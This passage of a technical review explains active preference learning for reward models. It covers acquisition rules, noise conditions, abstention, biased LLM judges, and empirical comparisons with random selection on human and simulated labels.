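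Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, express this as a subtraction. Let A be the information about human preferences that the labels would carry if the judge's bias were known, D the information about the bias itself, and C the overlap between them. The information that remains about human preferences is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

A pair that looks informative can lose most of its value in this subtraction. Calibrating the judge beforehand does not solve the problem, because biases that cancel out across a reference data set may not do so in the pairs that an acquisition rule selects. Du and colleagues tested a rule that maximizes the information left after the subtraction, with extra weight on errors that would change the policy. The test used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with 17 judges and 15 labeling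 budgets. The rule cut regret, an estimate of how much worse the resulting policy would be than the best one, by 29% on average compared with a matched rule that omitted the subtraction.

### Asking questions that people can answer

Robotics researchers met the problem of unanswerable questions early because their methods often design the two options, not just choose existing ones. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second seems equally likely to be right. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but the user cannot see the difference. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 would split them at the same point and be far easier to answer.

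The popular method at the time, volume removal, chose the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of possible reward functions. With two options, its objective is

1 − E[P(A)² + P(B)²],

where P(A) and P(B) are the chances of each answer under a given reward function and E averages over the reward functions that are still possible. This can never exceed one half, and two identical options always reach one half. Bıyık and colleagues thus proved that a question with no content is an optimal solution. Volume removal worked in practice only because the optimization usually got stuck on other questions first.

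They replaced it with mutual information, as in BALD. This is the total entropy, which they interpreted as the robot's uncertainty about the answer, minus the expected entropy, which they interpreted as the person's own uncertainty. A question scores well if the robot cannot predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. Identical options score zero, the lowest possible value.

This seems to conflict with the Fisher information, which is highest when the annotator's answer is a coin toss. The difference is one of timing. Early in learning, plausible reward models can make confident but opposite predictions about a pair that the person finds easy. Later the surviving models roughly agree, and such pairs run out. The mutual information is then approximately

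0.72 × p(1 − p) × V bits,

where V is the variance of the reward difference across the models. Near-ties come out ahead again if V is the same for all pairs. But V is close to zero for nearly identical responses, because every model gives them nearly the same reward.

Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users in each of four robot tasks. Questions chosen by mutual information revealed the users' reward functions faster than questions chosen by volume removal in all four tasks and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The researchers then asked 15 people about two simulated tasks and 12 people about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior the robot learned from their answers to those questions.

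A robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. If the burden of each question is measured in the same units as information, the robot should stop once no remaining question would provide enough information to justify its burden. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for their objective. The calculation still depends on the assumed model of how people answer. Their model can include an "About Equal" option, with a parameter for the smallest difference a person can perceive.

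The methods of Bıyık and Shen have nearly the same goal. When uncertainty about the weights is roughly normal, choosing pairs by mutual information amounts to a D-optimal design that takes earlier labels into account. Bıyık and colleagues used a few hand-chosen features and labels from real people, while Shen and colleagues used a language model's learned features and simulated labels.

### Neither too close nor too far apart

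*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) changes the model of the annotator instead. It assumes that people struggle to choose between options that are almost identical, and between options so different that there is no shared basis for comparing them.

In their model, each user has an ideal point in a space of features and prefers the option closer to it. Let D_A and D_B be the squared distances from the ideal point to the two options. The usual approach applies the logistic function to a multiple of D_B − D_A, which makes far-apart options the easiest to judge. Nadagouda and colleagues instead let the noise in each perceived distance grow with the distance itself:

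P(A over B) = σ( (D_B − D_A) / (k √(D_A² + D_B²)) ),

where k sets the noise level. Suppose k is 0.5 and the user's ideal point lies 1 unit to the right of the midpoint between two options on a line.

| Distance of each option from the midpoint | Chance of picking the closer option | Same chance under the usual model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | 63% | Almost 100% |

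The usual model, shown in the last column, applies the logistic function directly to D_B − D_A. In the new model, reliability is highest when the options are as far from the midpoint as the user is, and it falls as the options move closer to the midpoint or farther from it.

Info-Synth constructs the pair with the highest mutual information under this model. The total entropy is highest when the midpoint of the two options is at the current estimate of the user's ideal point, because the model then gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen. The expected entropy is lowest when the options are a moderate distance apart along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. A good first guess for each option's distance from the midpoint is the square root of the estimate's total variance. This distance shrinks as the estimate improves, so the two options become more similar.

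Uncertainty sampling would rate all of these pairs as maximally uncertain. The method also chooses from the many pairs with a 50% prediction, but it picks one that the user should be able to answer.

Constructing options works for a robot's settings, but responses from a language model usually come from a fixed pool. For a fixed pool, Nadagouda and colleagues shortlist existing pairs whose midpoint and separation are close to the ideal, then compute the mutual information only for the shortlist.

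Nadagouda and colleagues ran three sets of experiments:

- With simulated users, Info-Synth found the ideal point more accurately than random questions. An earlier method for constructing questions did about as well when noise was very low but fell behind when it was higher. That method was designed for a different response model, so the comparison favors Info-Synth.
- On human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, the shortlist method predicted individual users' preferences about as accurately as a search through every pair, in much less time. The three users had labeled between 837 and 1,874 pairs each.
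- In a simulation of a wheeled robot that had to follow a path, Info-Synth tuned the controller's three settings with the lowest tracking error in every experiment. A formula stood in for the human. It answered close comparisons almost at random and lopsided ones almost perfectly.

Neither experiment tests whether people find very different options hard to compare. The robot experiment assumed the opposite, and the Reddit experiment compared ways of choosing pairs, not models of how people answer. The claim is plausible for two responses with different purposes, such as a refusal and a poem. But two answers to the same question may differ greatly and still be easy to rank because one is wrong.

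### What people do with close pairs

There is better evidence that people struggle when options are too close. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people 105 pairs of videos of a walking robot and asked which video came closer to a reference. On the closest pairs, people answered "Can't decide" about 60% of the time, but when they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time. If they had guessed instead of answering "Can't decide", they would have been right on about 62% of those pairs. Their labels would therefore have carried some information, unlike those of an annotator who always guesses when the difference between options is below a threshold.

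Kadokawa and colleagues also note that people may be unable to choose between two movements that look quite different, because they are equally good or equally bad. So a "Can't decide" answer alone does not show which kind of near-tie a pair is.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps to avoid pairs that people cannot judge. The method uses earlier answers to learn a map of robot movement clips, in which clips that people can tell apart lie far from each other. It favors pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, then picks those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. The comparison method used ensemble disagreement alone.

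Human labelers on a simulated walking task could answer 63% of the questions from CLARIFY and 53% of those from the comparison method. Of the answers they gave, 87% were correct with CLARIFY and 67% with the comparison method. For every 100 questions, CLARIFY therefore produced about 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, against 36 correct and 18 wrong for the comparison method. The robot trained on CLARIFY's labels earned a reward of 421, compared with 266 for the other. This was a small test, with three runs of 100 labels per method, but it shows that even a rule aimed at epistemic uncertainty can use many of its questions on pairs that people cannot judge.

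However, choosing only the clearest pairs worked less well than CLARIFY. When Mu and colleagues tried it with a scripted annotator that skipped close pairs, the robot's success rate fell from 78% to 61% on a dial-turning task and from 68% to 49% on a sweeping task. They think the clearest pairs were too similar to one another, so each new label repeated much of the information in earlier ones.

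## How label noise limits what active selection can save

Fisher information gives the value of a single label, but a developer also needs to know how many labels active selection saves over a whole project compared with random selection. Learning theorists have studied this question for decades, mostly for classifiers. In their results, the savings depend on how often the labeler errs near the decision boundary, where the better choice switches from one answer to the other. Active selection concentrates labeling there, where labels are often least reliable.

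The theory's measure of a model is its excess error, which is how much more often it mispredicts labels than the best possible model would. An excess error of 0.01 means one extra misprediction per 100 labels. If 75% of people prefer response A, predicting A is wrong 25% of the time and predicting B is wrong 75% of the time, so predicting B adds 50 percentage points of error on that pair. If only 51% prefer A, predicting B adds just 2 points.

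### Searching for a threshold

Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, analyzed the simplest case, where each item is a number x between 0 and 1 and the better answer changes at an unknown threshold. In preference pairs where response A is always more detailed than response B, x could measure how much longer A is. Most people would then prefer A below the threshold and B above it.

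If the oracle never errs, the learner can ask about x = 0.5, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. Six labels bring the excess error below 0.01. Random sampling needs about 100, because its error after n labels is proportional to 1/n.

One wrong answer would send this search into the wrong half for good. Probabilistic bisection avoids that by keeping a probability distribution over the threshold's position and always querying the oracle at the median. If the oracle is right 80% of the time, its first answer puts 80% of the probability on the side it indicates and leaves 20% on the other, so later answers can outweigh a wrong one.

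This works very well under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, where the oracle's accuracy is at least a fixed margin c above 50% on every item, however close to the threshold. For a version of the algorithm that is easier to analyze, the excess error after n labels is at most √2 exp(−nc²/2). With c = 0.3, about 110 labels guarantee an excess error of at most 0.01, and about 50 more guarantee 0.001. Random sampling would need ten times as many labels to reach 0.001 as to reach 0.01.

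### The noise exponent

Bounded noise rules out near-ties, so it is a poor description of most preference data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the oracle's accuracy falls smoothly to 50% as the reward difference approaches zero. The Tsybakov noise condition, named after a statistician, describes how quickly accuracy falls. In the version that Castro and Nowak use, the chance P(x) that the oracle prefers A behaves near the threshold t like

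|P(x) − 1/2| ≈ c |x − t|^(k−1),

where the exponent k is at least 1. At k = 1, the probability jumps across 50%, which is bounded noise. At k = 2, it crosses 50% in a straight line. For larger k, it is flat around the threshold, and the labels there are close to coin tosses over a wide range.

The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, where σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. Bradley–Terry labels therefore have k = 2 if the reward difference changes at a steady rate as x passes the threshold. Castro and Nowak think k = 2 is also the most likely case in practice, because errors in measuring x would smooth out any jump.

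The worst-case excess error provably cannot fall faster than n^(−k/(2k−2)) for an active learner when k is above 1, or n^(−k/(2k−1)) for random sampling. Suitable algorithms reach the random-sampling rate, and reach the active rate up to a logarithmic factor.

The formulas follow from how precisely n labels can locate the threshold. Suppose the threshold has two possible locations, a distance s apart. Between them, the probability of either label differs from 1/2 by roughly s^(k−1), so telling the two locations apart takes about 1/s^(2k−2) labels from that gap. An active learner can put all n labels there, which gives s ≈ n^(−1/(2k−2)). With random sampling, only a fraction s of the labels land in the gap, which gives s ≈ n^(−1/(2k−1)). Misplacing the threshold by s affects a fraction s of the items and adds about s^(k−1) to the error on each, so the excess error is about s^k.

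The next table converts these rates into the number of labels needed for an excess error of 0.01. The numbers ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparisons between them are meaningful.

| Exponent k | Active | Random | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grows with the logarithm of the precision | 100 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 22 | 460 | 22 times |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 3 | 460 | 2,200 | 4.6 times |
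| 5 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 4,000 | 6,300 | 1.6 times |

As k grows, both columns approach 10,000 and the saving disappears, because the labels of points near the threshold no longer show which side the points are on. The saving is larger when the target error is smaller. At k = 2, reaching an excess error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels with active learning and 32,000 with random sampling.

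In their earlier paper, *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak simulated the case k = 2 with 1,000 randomly placed thresholds. The active learner had a lower error than the passive learner at every budget, and both errors fell at the predicted rates.

### When the saving is smaller than tenfold

The tenfold saving at k = 2 assumes that the learner knows nothing about P(x) except how it behaves near the threshold. Labels far from the threshold then don't help locate it, so random sampling wastes most of its labels. A reward model assumes much more because it uses the same weights for every pair, so a label on a lopsided pair also helps locate the ties.

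If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, standard statistical theory shows that the excess error under random sampling falls as 1/n, just as it does under active selection. Active selection then improves only the constant, by an amount that depends on the Fisher information. This improvement can still matter if most pairs in the pool are lopsided or nearly identical. The tenfold figure applies best when the Bradley–Terry curve poorly predicts how people answer on pairs that are not close to tied, and it is not a forecast for reward models.

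The number of labels needed also grows with the number of features. *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (Wang and Singh, 2014) studies flat boundaries that pass through the origin. A linear reward model has such a boundary because it prefers A whenever the weighted sum of the feature differences is positive. With d features and k = 2, their active learner has an excess error of about d/n, so the 100 labels in the table become 100 per feature. They also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate, even if the data are uniform and the learner can make up its own questions.

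Curved boundaries are even harder. With 11 features, k = 2 and a boundary that may bend sharply, Castro and Nowak's formulas give an error of about 0.22 for active learning and 0.24 for random sampling after 10,000 labels. Active learning would still need far fewer labels to reach any given error, but a developer with a fixed budget would get only a slightly lower error.

### Discarding pairs inside an active learner

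*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) extended the comparison to almost any kind of classifier. Its noise condition caps the share of items within any given distance of a 50–50 split. At k = 2 the cap is proportional to that distance, so the cap for pairs on which people split between 45–55 and 55–45 is half the cap for pairs between 40–60 and 60–40. The paper proves that active learning has the better rate for every finite k above 1, provided that the set of possible classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility.

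When k is 2 or more, the saving has the same form as in the one-dimensional case. For smaller k, it depends on the kind of rule being learned. Suppose people prefer the shorter answer except on one narrow, unknown range of prompts. Labels outside that range don't reveal where it is, so the learner has to search for it more or less at random, even if every label is correct. For such rules, the saving is greatest at k = 2 and shrinks as k falls and the labels become cleaner, because random sampling improves while active learning does not.

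If a developer knows only the rate ν at which the best possible model would mispredict labels, the saving that Hanneke and Yang can guarantee is a factor of about 1/ν, however precise the result has to be. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that about one label in six went to the worse response. That would limit the guaranteed saving to about sixfold, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

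Their algorithm needs a way to cope with noisy labels without spending the whole budget on them. It has three parts:

- It divides the items into small groups in which nearly all items should have the same best answer. To find that answer, it requests labels for different items in the group until the majority is clear.
- It discards an item if its group has used too many labels without producing a clear majority. The limit becomes stricter as the data set grows, so the items that remain are less and less noisy.
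- It treats the majority answers as if they were free of noise, and asks about a new item only if the classifiers that fit all earlier answers disagree about it.

The reason for the second step is that the closest decisions cost the most and matter the least:

| How people split | Labels for a 95% chance of finding the true majority | Extra error if the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 75–25 | 9 | 50 points |
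| 55–45 | 270 | 10 points |
| 51–49 | 6,800 | 2 points |

Seeking uncertain items and discarding them are therefore compatible. The algorithm selects items that the classifiers disagree about and discards those that still look random after many labels. This is a more careful test than a small score gap, which may only mean that the scoring model cannot tell two responses apart. Unlike dropping high-loss pairs, it never discards an item because of a single surprising label.

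### Trapped among coin tosses

The Tsybakov condition limits the number of near-ties, but a real pool may be full of them. In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, Zhu and Nowak (2022) define weaker conditions that allow any number of items at or extremely close to 50%. They call these conditions noise-seeking because such items can lead an active learner toward noise. An annotator who guesses when the reward difference is below 1, and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry, produces such a pool. For every pair, the probability that the annotator prefers the higher-reward response is then either 50% or at least 73%.

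Preference pairs whose labels are equally likely to go either way do no direct harm, since neither prediction is better than the other. But they are a problem for a learner that requests a label whenever it cannot rule out a 50% probability, because it can never rule that out for these pairs and so keeps requesting labels.

Suppose that in 999 of every 1,000 pairs, the responses differ only in wording and people split evenly between them. In the remaining pair, one response asks a useful clarifying question, and 90% of people prefer it. A learner that does not know this can request 1,000 labels and sees the pairs in random order. It cannot rule out an even split for either kind of pair, so it requests a label for nearly every pair. It has a 37% chance of using all its labels without seeing a pair of the rare kind.

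A better learner would detect after about 400 labels that preferences on the common kind are close to even. It could then skip those pairs and use its remaining 600 labels on the rare kind. Three of those labels would identify the majority preference 97% of the time. The learner would have to look through about 3,000 more pairs to find them, but unlabeled pairs are easy to get.

Zhu and Nowak prove a general version of this. For any sufficiently large budget B, there is a problem on which every learner of the first type has an expected excess error of at least some constant times 1/B. Their algorithm can reach a much smaller error on the same problem with the same budget. Uncertainty sampling has a similar weakness because it selects pairs with predictions near 50% first.

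The trap exists only if the learner learns nothing about other pairs from labels on the coin-toss pairs. This is the case when the two responses are nearly identical or the annotators are guessing, but not when the responses are very different but equally good and the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Near-ties can also affect the best rate any learner can reach. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) shows that, for learners that assume little about the shape of P(x), allowing many items at exactly 50% can remove any advantage over random sampling.

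### Letting the model abstain

Zhu and Nowak's algorithm avoids this problem by letting the classifier abstain, which here means that the model declines to predict, not that an annotator declines to choose. Each abstention incurs a loss of 1/2 − γ, where γ is a small number, so abstaining is penalized slightly less than guessing.

The algorithm keeps every model that fits the labels almost as well as the best one. For each new item, it finds the lowest and highest probabilities that these models predict. With γ = 0.05, it would treat four pairs as follows:

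| Range of predictions | Action |
|---|---|
| 60% to 90% | Predict A without a label |
| 10% to 45% | Predict B without a label |
| 30% to 70% | Request a label |
| 47% to 52% | Abstain without a label |

A learner that could not abstain would keep requesting labels for the last pair. Proving that a preference is 51% and not 49% takes thousands of labels, but a few hundred can show that it lies between 45% and 55%. Zhu and Nowak prove that the total number of labels grows only with powers of the logarithm of the desired precision, divided by γ². This exponential saving holds however many near-ties there are.

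Part of the saving comes from how abstentions are scored. If people split 51 to 49 on a pair, even the best prediction is wrong 49% of the time, while an abstention counts as only 0.45 of an error. Abstaining on such pairs therefore lowers the model's error on them by 4 percentage points, which can offset mistakes elsewhere. Zhu and Nowak point out that the exponential saving disappears if their model is compared with the best model that can also abstain.

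It also disappears at k = 2 if the model has to give an answer every time. The model must then guess where it would have abstained, and the number of labels needed returns to the figure in the active column of the earlier table. The algorithm still protects against the trap, since its guarantees stay nearly the same when the pool is full of pairs whose labels are coin tosses. A reward model could do something similar to abstaining by giving both responses the same score, so that the policy is rewarded equally for either.

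### Assumptions that fail for language models

These results assume that the developer's candidate models include the right one. Zhu and Nowak's main theorem requires one candidate to predict the true preference probability on every item. They relax this requirement, but the best candidate's largest error still cannot exceed the desired excess error. For a target excess error of 0.01, some reward model would have to be within one percentage point of the truth on every pair. Nobody can check that for a language model, and Bradley–Terry cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

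Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, extends active learning with abstention to neural networks. This allows for more realistic models, but the network still has to be able to approximate the true preferences. If no candidate is right, Hanneke and Yang's bounds leave it unclear whether active learning always helps. There may be a more recent answer: *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Hanneke with the title "Agnostic active learning is always better than passive learning". ("Agnostic" means without assuming that any candidate is right.)

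Excess error in this theory also depends only on which response wins. RLHF uses the size of the reward difference as well, so two reward models with the same excess error can produce different policies.

Another common assumption is that the learner sees each answer before it asks the next question, but preference projects usually send pairs out in large batches. When the learner is searching for a threshold and every answer is correct, 20 questions asked one at a time narrow the range to about a millionth of its original width. Two batches of ten narrow it to 1/121 of the original width, and a single batch of 20 narrows it to 1/21.

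Labeling in batches takes away less of the benefit of active selection when labels are noisy. Wang and Singh's algorithm divides its labeling budget into equal rounds and, in each round, requests labels only for items close to the current estimate of the boundary. These items are chosen without using other answers from the same round, so annotators can work in parallel. For 10,000 labels, the formula gives about seven rounds of roughly 1,500 labels each. A developer therefore needs several rounds of labeling but does not have to retrain the model after every label.

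The assumption of independent errors is more dangerous. The proofs rely on mistakes averaging out, but an annotator who labels many pairs tends to repeat the same kind of mistake. Suppose each annotator labels 100 pairs of one kind, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. An average over 1,000 labels is then only as precise as one over about 170 independent labels.

Errors from a language-model judge or a fixed scoring model can be almost perfectly correlated. If the judge favors long answers, querying it on many similar pairs will produce a clear majority for the longer answers. These labels look almost noise-free, so the learner neither discards the pairs nor abstains. It quickly finds the judge's boundary, which may be far from the one people would draw.

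## Choosing pairs to label for a reward model

A developer who buys labels for a reward model usually works in rounds. The current model scores a pool of unlabeled pairs, an acquisition rule picks a batch, annotators label it, and the developer retrains the model. Random selection fits into the same loop, so it is the natural control. Without it, the developer can't tell whether an improvement came from the acquisition rule or from more frequent retraining.

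Most tests use a pool of pairs that people have already labeled. Researchers hide the labels and reveal only those for the pairs the rule picks. This avoids the expense of new labeling, but it limits the rule to responses already in the pool. Gleave and Irving point out that such tests may understate the benefit of active learning, since newly written responses could form more informative pairs.

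### What the rules target

Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and let x be the feature difference between two responses. The current model gives an estimate ẑ of their reward difference. If H is the sum of the information matrices of the pairs labeled so far, the standard error of that estimate is about

s = √(xᵀ H⁻¹ x).

A confidence interval for the reward difference runs from ẑ − ks to ẑ + ks, where k depends on the required confidence. The common rules use these quantities in different ways:

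| Rule | Pair it picks |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | ẑ closest to zero |
| Ensemble disagreement | Largest variance in predicted probability across several reward models |
| Widest interval | Largest s |
| D-optimal design | Largest p(1 − p)s² |
| Remaining uncertainty | Largest ks minus the size of ẑ |

The D-optimal entry applies when adding one pair at a time. A new pair multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + p(1 − p)s², so the best addition has a wide interval and a predicted probability not too close to 0 or 1. G-optimal design, another classical method, allocates labels to minimize the largest standard error in the pool. Repeatedly labeling the pair with the widest interval is a simple approximation.

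Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use the widest-interval rule to choose both prompts and responses. They find the pair of responses with the largest s for each prompt, then label the pair with the largest s overall. They prove that the policy's loss of reward on its worst prompt shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. In their experiments, the rule beat random selection on movie reviews and on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data.

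Das and colleagues also construct a case in which choosing prompts at random fails. Suppose the two responses differ in only one feature for 999 of 1,000 prompts. For the last prompt, that feature favors the worse response, but a second feature outweighs it. A random sample of 50 prompts has a 95% chance of missing the last prompt, in which case the reward model learns nothing about the second feature and gets that prompt wrong. The widest-interval rule would select it by the second query at the latest, because labels on the other prompts carry no information about the second feature. Random selection fails here only because they judge a policy by its worst prompt, even if it gets the other 999 right.

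### Why the location of an interval matters

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses four example pairs to show a weakness of the widest-interval rule. One pair has a wide interval that lies entirely above zero, and another has a narrower interval that includes zero. The first interval already shows which response is better, so a label on the second pair is more useful if the goal is to rank responses correctly.

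The following table extends the idea with made-up numbers:

| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Interval | Remaining uncertainty | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 | Widest interval |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.6 to 1.2 | 0.6 | Remaining uncertainty |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | Uncertainty sampling |
| 4 | −1.3 | −3.0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | D-optimal design |

The remaining uncertainty is Zhao and Jun's own measure:

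remaining uncertainty = ks − |ẑ|.

It is how much the interval would have to shrink on each side to exclude zero. A negative value means the better response is already clear.

Uncertainty sampling picks pair 3 because its prediction is closest to 50%, but the model's estimate of that reward difference is already quite precise. This is often true of pairs of nearly identical responses, because s shrinks in proportion to the feature difference. The remaining-uncertainty rule skips them without a separate check for duplicates.

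The rule resembles uncertainty sampling when the multiplier k is close to zero and the widest-interval rule when k is large. Zhao and Jun's proofs use a large k, about 8.6 for 10,000 different pairs and a 5% chance of error, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. A developer would probably have to tune k.

The interval also must describe the difference between the two rewards. *RewardUQ* computes a pair's limits by combining the top of one response's range with the bottom of the other's. If two nearly identical responses each have a reward somewhere between −1 and 1, this gives an interval from −2 to 2, even though the difference must be close to zero. A rule that selects pairs whose intervals contain zero would then use up labels on near-duplicates.

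### Dividing a whole budget

The remaining-uncertainty rule is a shortcut that picks one pair at a time. Zhao and Jun also ask how to divide a whole labeling budget if the true weights θ were known. Let λ be the share of labels that each pair receives and H(λ) the average information per label. The best division minimizes

max over pairs of √(xᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ x) / |θ·x|.

The numerator alone would give a G-optimal design. The denominator, the pair's true reward difference, sets how precise the estimate has to be. A difference of 0.1 requires a standard error ten times smaller than a difference of 1 does, and so about 100 times as many labels.

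If another pair involves the same trade-off as the close pair on a larger scale, such as a bigger gain in accuracy for a bigger loss of warmth, the objective allows the developer to label that pair instead and infer which response is preferred in the close one.

Because θ is unknown, the algorithm alternates between estimating it and choosing pairs, starting with a warm-up batch. After each round, it takes a pair off the unsettled list if the estimated reward difference exceeds a threshold, then halves the threshold. At the end, it collects a second label for every comparison made after the warm-up and fits the final model only to these new labels. The proof relies on this step because its confidence intervals do not hold when earlier labels influence the choice of pairs. The relabeling nearly doubles the number of labels, and the version that Zhao and Jun tested omits it.

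One of their examples shows how much the location of an interval can matter. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each testing a different feature. Ninety-nine have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a difference of 0.1. The widest-interval rule spreads its labels almost evenly across the pairs, so it needs on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to find the better response in the last pair. The remaining-uncertainty rule stops labeling a pair once the better response is clear, so it needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

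The theory assumes that no pair is an exact tie, because a true difference of zero would make the denominator zero and no number of labels would be enough. Very small differences also waste labels. If the last pair in the example had a difference of 0.01, the better rule would need about 10,100 labels and would use 99% of them on two responses that are practically equal. Ranking every pair correctly requires those labels, but a policy trained on the reward model would gain almost nothing from them. A developer could avoid the waste by also treating a pair as settled when its whole interval lies close to zero, much as Zhu and Nowak's classifier abstains.

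### Results on the helpful-harmless data

Zhao and Jun tested the remaining-uncertainty rule on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, using the recorded labels. A frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model supplied the features, so training changed only the final weights. Each round added 50 labels, and the results are averages over 50 random splits of the data.

Choosing pairs with the rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out labels than random selection, uncertainty sampling, the widest-interval rule or D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well at first and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and ended up close to the new rule. This fits the formula ks − |ẑ|, in which ks matters most early on, when the intervals are wide, and |ẑ| matters most once they shrink. Zhao and Jun think D-optimal design stalled because it ignores the labels, though the formula they give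 for it depends on them slightly through p(1 − p).

They also checked whether the reward models could pick good responses. Another language model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, each reward model chose one, and two larger reward models scored the choices. The new rule did better than every alternative at all three labeling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was relatively small, and some of the confidence intervals for its improvement included zero.

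In a test on artificial data, uncertainty sampling settled far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. Of the 100 pairs in the pool, 40 were very similar to one another and had small differences in features and reward. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40 and collected so few labels on the rest that many easy pairs still had wide intervals. The algorithm based on the design objective settled the most pairs.

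### An early failure on human labels

Gleave and Irving made the first attempt to use active learning to train a language reward model, and they found no benefit. They had reason to expect one, because choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement had helped on about three quarters of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games in an earlier study. They also wanted to reduce labeling time, since they calculated that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work.

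In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 417 million parameters on the human comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. For each of 4,096 labels, they drew 16 pairs at random and used a rule to pick one. The three rules were uncertainty sampling, the variance of the ensemble's predictions, and Thompson sampling, which picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the candidate that member scores highest. Over five runs, none of the rules did significantly better than random selection.

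Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because of label noise. In their data, the noise varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty, so the pairs with predictions closest to 50% were mostly pairs people disagreed on.

Ensemble variance should have avoided this problem, but its rank correlation with the model's actual error never exceeded 0.36. All members had started from the same language model, with only a new final layer and a different sample of the data to distinguish them. Gleave and Irving argue that staying close to a pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed but makes the members too similar to disagree in useful ways. They suggest training several smaller language models from scratch instead. Judging by *RewardUQ*, starting from a model already trained as a reward model would help and would take less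 compute, but most earlier studies did not do this.

### Repetitive batches

Two years later, Melo and colleagues pointed out that BALD and similar rules score each pair separately, so the highest-scoring pairs in a batch often resemble one another. Once the model has learned from a few of them, labels for the others add little. Scoring whole batches would solve this, but there are far too many possible batches to score them all, and even approximate methods take a lot of computing power.

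Their method, BAL-PM, scores each pair by its epistemic uncertainty plus a second term. This term is higher for prompts that make the chosen set more varied, measured by the entropy of the prompts in the language model's internal feature space. A very uncertain pair can therefore score lower than a slightly less uncertain one if the batch already contains several prompts similar to its own. Label noise cannot affect the second term, because that term depends only on the prompts.

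BAL-PM needed 33 to 68% fewer labels than random selection on two sets of human preferences. This is good evidence that active selection can work with real human labels. The result does not fully explain the earlier failure, though, because Gleave and Irving picked each pair from only 16 random candidates, which makes long runs of near-duplicates less likely.

Rules based on intervals can build varied batches without an extra term for diversity. The width of an interval depends mainly on which pairs have labels and hardly at all on what the labels are, so the program can add a pair to the batch, update H as if its label had arrived, and recompute every interval before picking the next pair. Pairs similar to the one just added will then have narrower intervals and lower scores. An ensemble can't do this, because its disagreement changes only when it trains on actual labels.

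### Ten times fewer labels from a simulated annotator

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a much larger gain. Its method trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the performance of ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000.

All of these labels came from a reward model rather than from people. The reward model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google had trained it on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and drew a label at random using that probability, so the noise in the labels followed the formula exactly. Such a simulated annotator never guesses just because two responses are close, and it has one set of preferences, whereas a group of people would have many. The same reward model also scored the final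 policies, so the result shows how quickly a policy can learn to score well on that model.

The tenfold figure combines the effects of two changes. In the offline version, the original policy generated all the responses, and the reward model was finished before the policy started to learn. The new method was online and updated both models after every 64 labels, so later comparisons used responses from a better policy. It also selected which responses to compare, though not which prompts to use. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs, and the method sent for labeling the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference across an ensemble of 100 small networks.

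To separate the effects of online training and active selection, Asghari and colleagues ran a control that trained online and generated 16 responses per prompt, but compared two of them at random. It did better than offline training and worse than the full method. They plot all the learning curves and conclude that online training and active selection each bring large gains, but they do not state how many labels active selection alone saves. The tenfold saving is therefore not an estimate of what a developer would gain by adding active selection to a pipeline that already trains online.

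With earlier online training methods, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the signal that sets how strongly training reinforces each response. The tenfold figure depends on this change, which is unrelated to the choice of pairs.

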